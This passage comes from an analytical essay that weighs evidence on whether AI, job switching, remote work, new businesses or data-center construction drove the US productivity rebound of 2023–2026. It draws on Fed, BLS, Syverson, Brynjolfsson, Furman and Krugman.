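Goolsbee proposed comparing industries to distinguish between the explanations. If workers had found better jobs, or if there were more start-ups, productivity should have improved in many industries. If remote work was responsible, the gains should have been largest where it was most common. Gains from a new technology might instead start in the industries that make it or use it most and spread from there, as they did with electricity and computers.

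Economists at the Chicago Fed ranked 63 industries by how much more each had contributed to productivity growth from 2020 to the third quarter of 2024 than from 2008 to 2019. Goolsbee said seven or eight of the top ten looked "tech or AI intensive", including internet publishing, e-commerce and computer systems design.

The gains were not broad. *Quarterly Industry-Level Labor Productivity Data for the U.S.* found that industries with falling productivity produced 31% of the private nonfarm economy's value added after the pandemic began, up from 25% before it. The main ones were wholesale trade, insurance and transportation. This counts against the idea that Americans across the economy had found jobs that suited them better.

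It is much weaker evidence against the other two explanations. Data processing and professional services, which did well in the Chicago Fed's figures, are also the industries best suited to remote work, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Does Working from Home Boost Productivity Growth*. The new high-tech firms that Pardue describes would also raise productivity mostly in technology industries. Goolsbee's list therefore can't show whether a software company became more productive because of its tools, its remote staff or its new competitors.

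The ranking is even weaker evidence for generative AI. Of the 19 quarters in the later period, 12 had passed by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. The ranking doesn't separate growth before that date from growth after it, so an industry could rank high entirely because of changes in 2020 and 2021. The Conversable Economist blog pointed to one such change, the huge increase in the use of online services during the pandemic.

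Where AI did help, it may have been older machine learning rather than generative AI. According to the Chicago Fed article, online retailers mostly used AI to suggest products based on customers' clicks. Rock thought this older kind of AI was more likely to be showing up in the figures. The article also lists housing first among the main contributors to productivity growth since 2020, and chatbots are very unlikely to have caused that growth.

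In 2025, Goolsbee said that an association with technology didn't prove that AI was a technology on the scale of electricity, only that the growth might last. In *Remarks at the Hoover Institution Monetary Policy Conference 2026*, he recalled arguing that the increase "looked to be tech/AI related". Growth has lasted longer than a one-time gain would suggest, averaging about 2.5% a year from 2023 to mid-2026, according to the Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026). But several one-time gains in succession could produce the same average. To credit generative AI, economists would need to show that productivity accelerated after 2022 in the industries that used it.

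## What the data of 2025 and 2026 say about AI

AI could have been raising productivity by 2025 or 2026 even if it had nothing to do with the jump in 2023. The evidence on the start of the rebound points mainly to other causes. The later years are harder to judge because many more businesses were using AI by then, and technology companies were spending enormous sums on the data centers that run it.

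### How the rebound began

Chad Syverson, the University of Chicago economist who helped develop the J-curve, writes in an August 2026 essay for the Economic Innovation Group that productivity has grown about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5% in the 2010s. When the acceleration began, AI investment was still small relative to the economy, while job changes and business formation had recently surged. Syverson concludes that the timing "leans against AI being the sole initial cause".

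Syverson's start date is before ChatGPT's release, and the spring of 2023 was only a few months after it, so generative AI was at most a minor cause of the early gains.

Syverson thinks AI could now be starting to contribute to productivity growth, even if something else began the acceleration. By 2025, AI investment was large enough to stand out in the national totals, and businesses were adopting AI faster. The longer productivity growth stays high, the more plausible he thinks a contribution from AI becomes.

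Syverson also looked for an effect by comparing sectors. For each one, he calculated how much more it added to national productivity growth in 2019–2025 than in 2007–2019, and compared that with the share of its companies using AI in a 2025 Census Bureau survey. Sectors that used more AI tended to improve more, but the relationship was weak enough to be due to chance. The main exception was retail, which improved a lot but used little AI. The correlation is more than twice as strong without retail, but removing the worst-fitting point usually strengthens a correlation, and Syverson admits that leaving retail out means "treading on thin statistical ice".

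Like the Chicago Fed's industry ranking, the comparison combines growth from before and after ChatGPT's release, so information and finance companies may have been improving for other reasons before they adopted AI.

### Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025

In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the productivity gains had arrived. Marginal Revolution's *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics* quotes his main argument. The government had lowered its count of new jobs by about 403,000, yet GDP growth remained strong, at 3.7% in the fourth quarter of 2025, which meant that fewer workers than previously counted were producing more output. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade.

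The job revision accounts for only a little of that difference. It lowered the count of US payroll jobs, which is roughly 160 million, by 403,000, or about 0.25%. If output stays the same, output per worker rises by about the same percentage.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics confirmed the direction of the change in March. It revised down hours worked for every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised productivity. It estimated productivity growth for 2025 at 2.2% when comparing annual averages, or 2.8% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. Brynjolfsson's 2.7% is close to the second figure, but the quarterly rates in the November 2026 release lower that figure to about 2.4%.

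The economy was clearly weaker at the end of 2025 than it had looked in February. The Bureau first estimated that nonfarm business output grew at a 2.6% rate in the fourth quarter, but by August it had cut the estimate to 1.3%. Neither number is directly comparable with Brynjolfsson's 3.7%, because nonfarm business output leaves out about a quarter of GDP.

Even on the revised figures, productivity grew faster in 2025 than was typical in the 2010s. But it grew more slowly than in 2024, when growth was 3.2% and fewer businesses were using AI. This is some evidence against AI being the main driver of the rebound, though AI's contribution could have grown while the gains from better job matches or new businesses faded.

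Brynjolfsson calls high output with much less labor "the hallmark of productivity growth", which is true whatever the cause. Employers may need fewer people because they use AI, or they may be getting more from their existing staff because new workers are scarce. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics, interviewed in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), attributed the slow growth in hours in 2026 to slow growth in the labor force. Marginal Revolution's comment that the statistics "hardly push the other way" is fair, since they make it harder to argue that productivity isn't improving, but they don't show that AI is responsible.

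### Growth after the utilization adjustment

The San Francisco Fed estimates TFP with and without an adjustment for utilization. *Something feels weird about this economy* (Smith 2026) reported in March that unadjusted TFP had grown quickly since late 2023. Adjusted TFP had a moderate burst of growth in 2023 and 2024, which faded in 2025.

The difference matters because heavier use of equipment can be mistaken for better technology. If output per hour grows 2.3%, and 0.8 points come from additional capital and 1.0 from running machines for more hours a day, only 0.5 points are left for new technology and everything else.

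Adjusted TFP grew fastest when few people were using generative AI at work and slowed as more did, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern AI should produce. The estimates are therefore good evidence that something else drove the early gains, and they cast doubt on a large AI effect in 2025.

The data are weaker evidence against a small AI effect than against a large one. The adjustment is only an estimate, and the government has revised output back to 2021 since Smith wrote. If businesses spent 2025 reorganizing around AI, the J-curve would also hold down measured TFP for a while.

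### The slowdown and recovery of 2026

Productivity growth weakened at the end of 2025 and then recovered. Productivity grew at a 3.6% rate in the third quarter of 2026, with output growing at 3.7% and hours at 0.1%, according to the latest Bureau of Labor Statistics release, from November 5, 2026, as reported in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

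| Quarter | August 2026 release | November 2026 release |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth, 2025 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| First, 2026 | 0.8% | about 1.5% |
| Second, 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Third, 2026 | not yet published | 3.6% |

The November figure for the first quarter is the rate that the other three quarters and the 2.1% annual growth imply.

The economist Dean Baker wrote *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data* before the second-quarter figures came out, so he saw only the weak part of this period. He assumed growth of 1.3% for that quarter, calculated an average of 1.1% over three quarters, and concluded that the boom was "not in the data". The August release raised that average to about 1.3%, and the November release to about 1.6%. There was a slowdown, but it was milder than Baker thought and it didn't last.

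Baker also used five-year averages of productivity growth to smooth out unusual quarters. The averages climbed back above 2% in 2023 and 2024, then fell again. But a five-year period ending in mid-2026 starts near the top of the pandemic spike, so the average would have dropped even if current growth had stayed the same.

His argument about the size of AI's effect is stronger. He cites a list of academic studies compiled by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. In the most optimistic study, Antonin Bergeaud projects that AI will add 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In the most pessimistic, Daron Acemoglu projects 0.07 points. The rebound added about one point a year from 2023 to 2025, so even Bergeaud's estimate would leave 40% to 70% of it unexplained. But these projections are averages over a decade or more, so the effect in any one year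 could differ.

Spending on AI was also still small. In June 2026, Azeem Azhar told Krugman that customers had spent about $90 billion on AI over the previous year, $60 billion of it in the United States. The US spending was about 0.2% of a $32 trillion economy. To raise American output by 1%, AI would have had to produce about $5 of extra output for every dollar customers spent there.

Such a return is possible, because useful software can be cheap. But Azhar had recently spoken to executives from about 30 finance businesses in New York, and none could point to an improvement of even 0.1% from their AI investments so far. All planned to spend more the next year. Just under 30% of S&P 500 companies had reported a generative AI project with a measurable result, though Azhar noted that they were under pressure to report one.

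Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, reached a similar judgment in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* in November 2026, calling the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". The third-quarter recovery doesn't contradict him, since it is only one quarter and the Bureau will revise the figure.

The best argument that AI was helping productivity by 2026 is that some of the other explanations had weakened. People were changing jobs much less than in 2021 and 2022, and Nicole Cervi, an economist at Wells Fargo, told Marketplace that this could be holding productivity back. Yet productivity grew faster than in the 2010s. AI is a reasonable explanation, along with the continuing boom in new businesses and the construction of data centers.

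### What data centers add

Building data centers can raise output per hour even if nobody becomes more productive by using AI. GDP counts new buildings and computers as investment when companies install them, before they have proved useful. If building data centers produces more value per hour than the average job, it raises the average.

Suppose an economy's workers produce $50 an hour over 1,000 hours, or $50,000 in all. If two of those hours move to building and equipping data centers, where workers produce $125 an hour, total output rises to $50,150. Output per hour rises 0.3%, even though no one has used AI yet.

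A finished data center can have very high output per hour because it needs so few workers. According to Krugman's *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?* (2026), a typical 200-megawatt center for training AI costs about $8.2 billion and employs 50 to 150 people. If 100 people each work there for 2,000 hours a year, and the center adds $1 billion of value a year, it adds $5,000 of value per hour of work. Most of that is a return on the equipment. When Azhar mentioned AI companies with revenues of $7 million to $10 million per employee, Krugman compared them to New Jersey's oil refineries, which have enormous revenue per employee because they employ so few people.

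However, running a data center doesn't necessarily raise GDP. If an insurer pays $1 million for AI services and produces no more as a result, its own contribution to GDP falls by $1 million, which cancels the AI company's gain. Building the data center raises GDP whether or not customers produce more.

Smith thinks data centers, rather than people using AI at work, are driving the productivity boom. He cites the economist Ernie Tedeschi, who found that the biggest swing had been in manufacturing productivity. According to the Bureau's March release, manufacturing productivity grew 2.0% in 2025, its best year since 2010. But it fell 0.4% in 2023 and grew only 0.3% in 2024, so manufacturing can't explain the first two years of the rebound. Growth then slowed to 0.9% over the year to the second quarter of 2026.

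Imports reduce the effect of data-center spending on GDP. If a company buys $1 billion of foreign servers, statisticians add $1 billion to GDP for the investment and subtract $1 billion for the imports. Smith points out that data centers and computing equipment were contributing about as much to GDP growth as in the dot-com boom, but investment figures can look that large before statisticians subtract imports. Furman estimates that data-center construction had raised US GDP by only about 0.3% by November 2026, because most of the money went to imports. He puts the gain at about 0.6% when he includes the effects of the accompanying stock market boom.

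The productivity gap was roughly 3% by 2025. Based on Furman's figures, data center construction could account for about a tenth of that gap, or less if it also added hours worked. Data centers therefore helped somewhat, but they don't explain the rebound.

### Krugman's views in 2026

Krugman was less definite about AI in 2026 than he had been in March 2023, when he expected its economic effects in the 2030s. Early in 2026 he criticized Trump administration officials who argued for lower interest rates because they said AI would raise productivity and reduce inflation. He wrote that AI might or might not bring big productivity gains, and that "nobody knows yet". Meanwhile, data centers were pushing up the prices of electricity and memory chips.

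In *Europe's Tech Lag*, Krugman questioned what measured productivity gains mean when technology companies produce most of them. He imagined a world in which America makes all the technology and Europe makes none. As American companies get better at making computers, measured productivity rises faster in America. But if those companies compete, computers become cheaper for everyone, so Europeans benefit too. He pointed out that output per worker grew much faster in California than in the rest of the United States from 1998 to 2024, but that Texans don't worry about falling behind.

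This is a reason not to treat the rebound as an equally large rise in American living standards. It doesn't show that the productivity gains were false, or that AI didn't cause them. The argument also depends on competition, because if a few American companies keep most of the gains as profit, their owners benefit more than foreign customers do.

In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (June 2026), Krugman called AI "certainly not a passing fad" but repeated that nobody knew how it would affect the economy. He thought writers who compared AI to electricity should give equal weight to the productivity boom after World War II, which radical new technologies did not drive, and to the computer boom, which ended sooner than people had hoped. The postwar boom shows that productivity can grow quickly for years without a breakthrough like AI.

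Later that month Krugman came close to saying that AI's gains were still missing from the productivity figures. He told Azhar that it was "feeling like a Solow moment", a reference to Robert Solow's remark about computers. Azhar agreed that the gains weren't in the figures yet, but noted that Brynjolfsson disagreed.

By October Krugman was more worried about how AI spending would affect workers. He argued that investment in data centers was displacing other investment. American workers use an average of about $700,000 in buildings and equipment each, so $8 billion invested elsewhere would support more than 10,000 jobs, compared with about 100 at a data center. He cited a forecast of more than $10 trillion in data-center spending through 2032 and estimated that the same money would employ roughly ten million more people in other industries. He expected this to lower wages rather than put ten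 million more people out of work.

If Krugman is right, data centers also add less to productivity than they appear to, because the factories and offices businesses would otherwise have built would have raised output too. But he gave some reason for doubt himself in June. Heavy competition for capital should push up interest rates, and he was surprised that inflation-adjusted rates were only about 2%, compared with about 4% at the peak of the 1990s technology boom. Foreign investors may also supply some of the money, leaving more for other American investment.

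In November, Krugman discussed AI with Furman and the economist Jared Bernstein. In *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman 2026), he described himself as "surprisingly uncertain" about whether AI was a bubble. He found AI companies' valuations hard to understand, because the big spenders of the dot-com era had captured little of the benefit from the internet. But he didn't see the popular enthusiasm for investing that he remembered from the late 1990s.

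Whether AI is a bubble depends mostly on future profits, not productivity. Bernstein thought it probably was a bubble but also expected AI to raise productivity significantly. Baker argued that share prices made sense only if productivity growth reached 4% to 5% a year, so AI could fall far short of investors' hopes and still make the economy noticeably more productive.

Krugman's remarks in these conversations give some support to Smith's October charge that he has a blind spot about new technology. In June he told Azhar that he couldn't quite work out what AI agents should be doing for him, and in November he said he understood very little of the technology. His October argument doesn't answer Smith, because data centers could take capital from other industries whether or not AI turned out to be useful. But a blind spot wouldn't make him wrong about the productivity figures. Syverson, who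 thinks AI may prove as important as electricity or the computer, also found no clear sign of a large AI effect in them, and neither did Furman.
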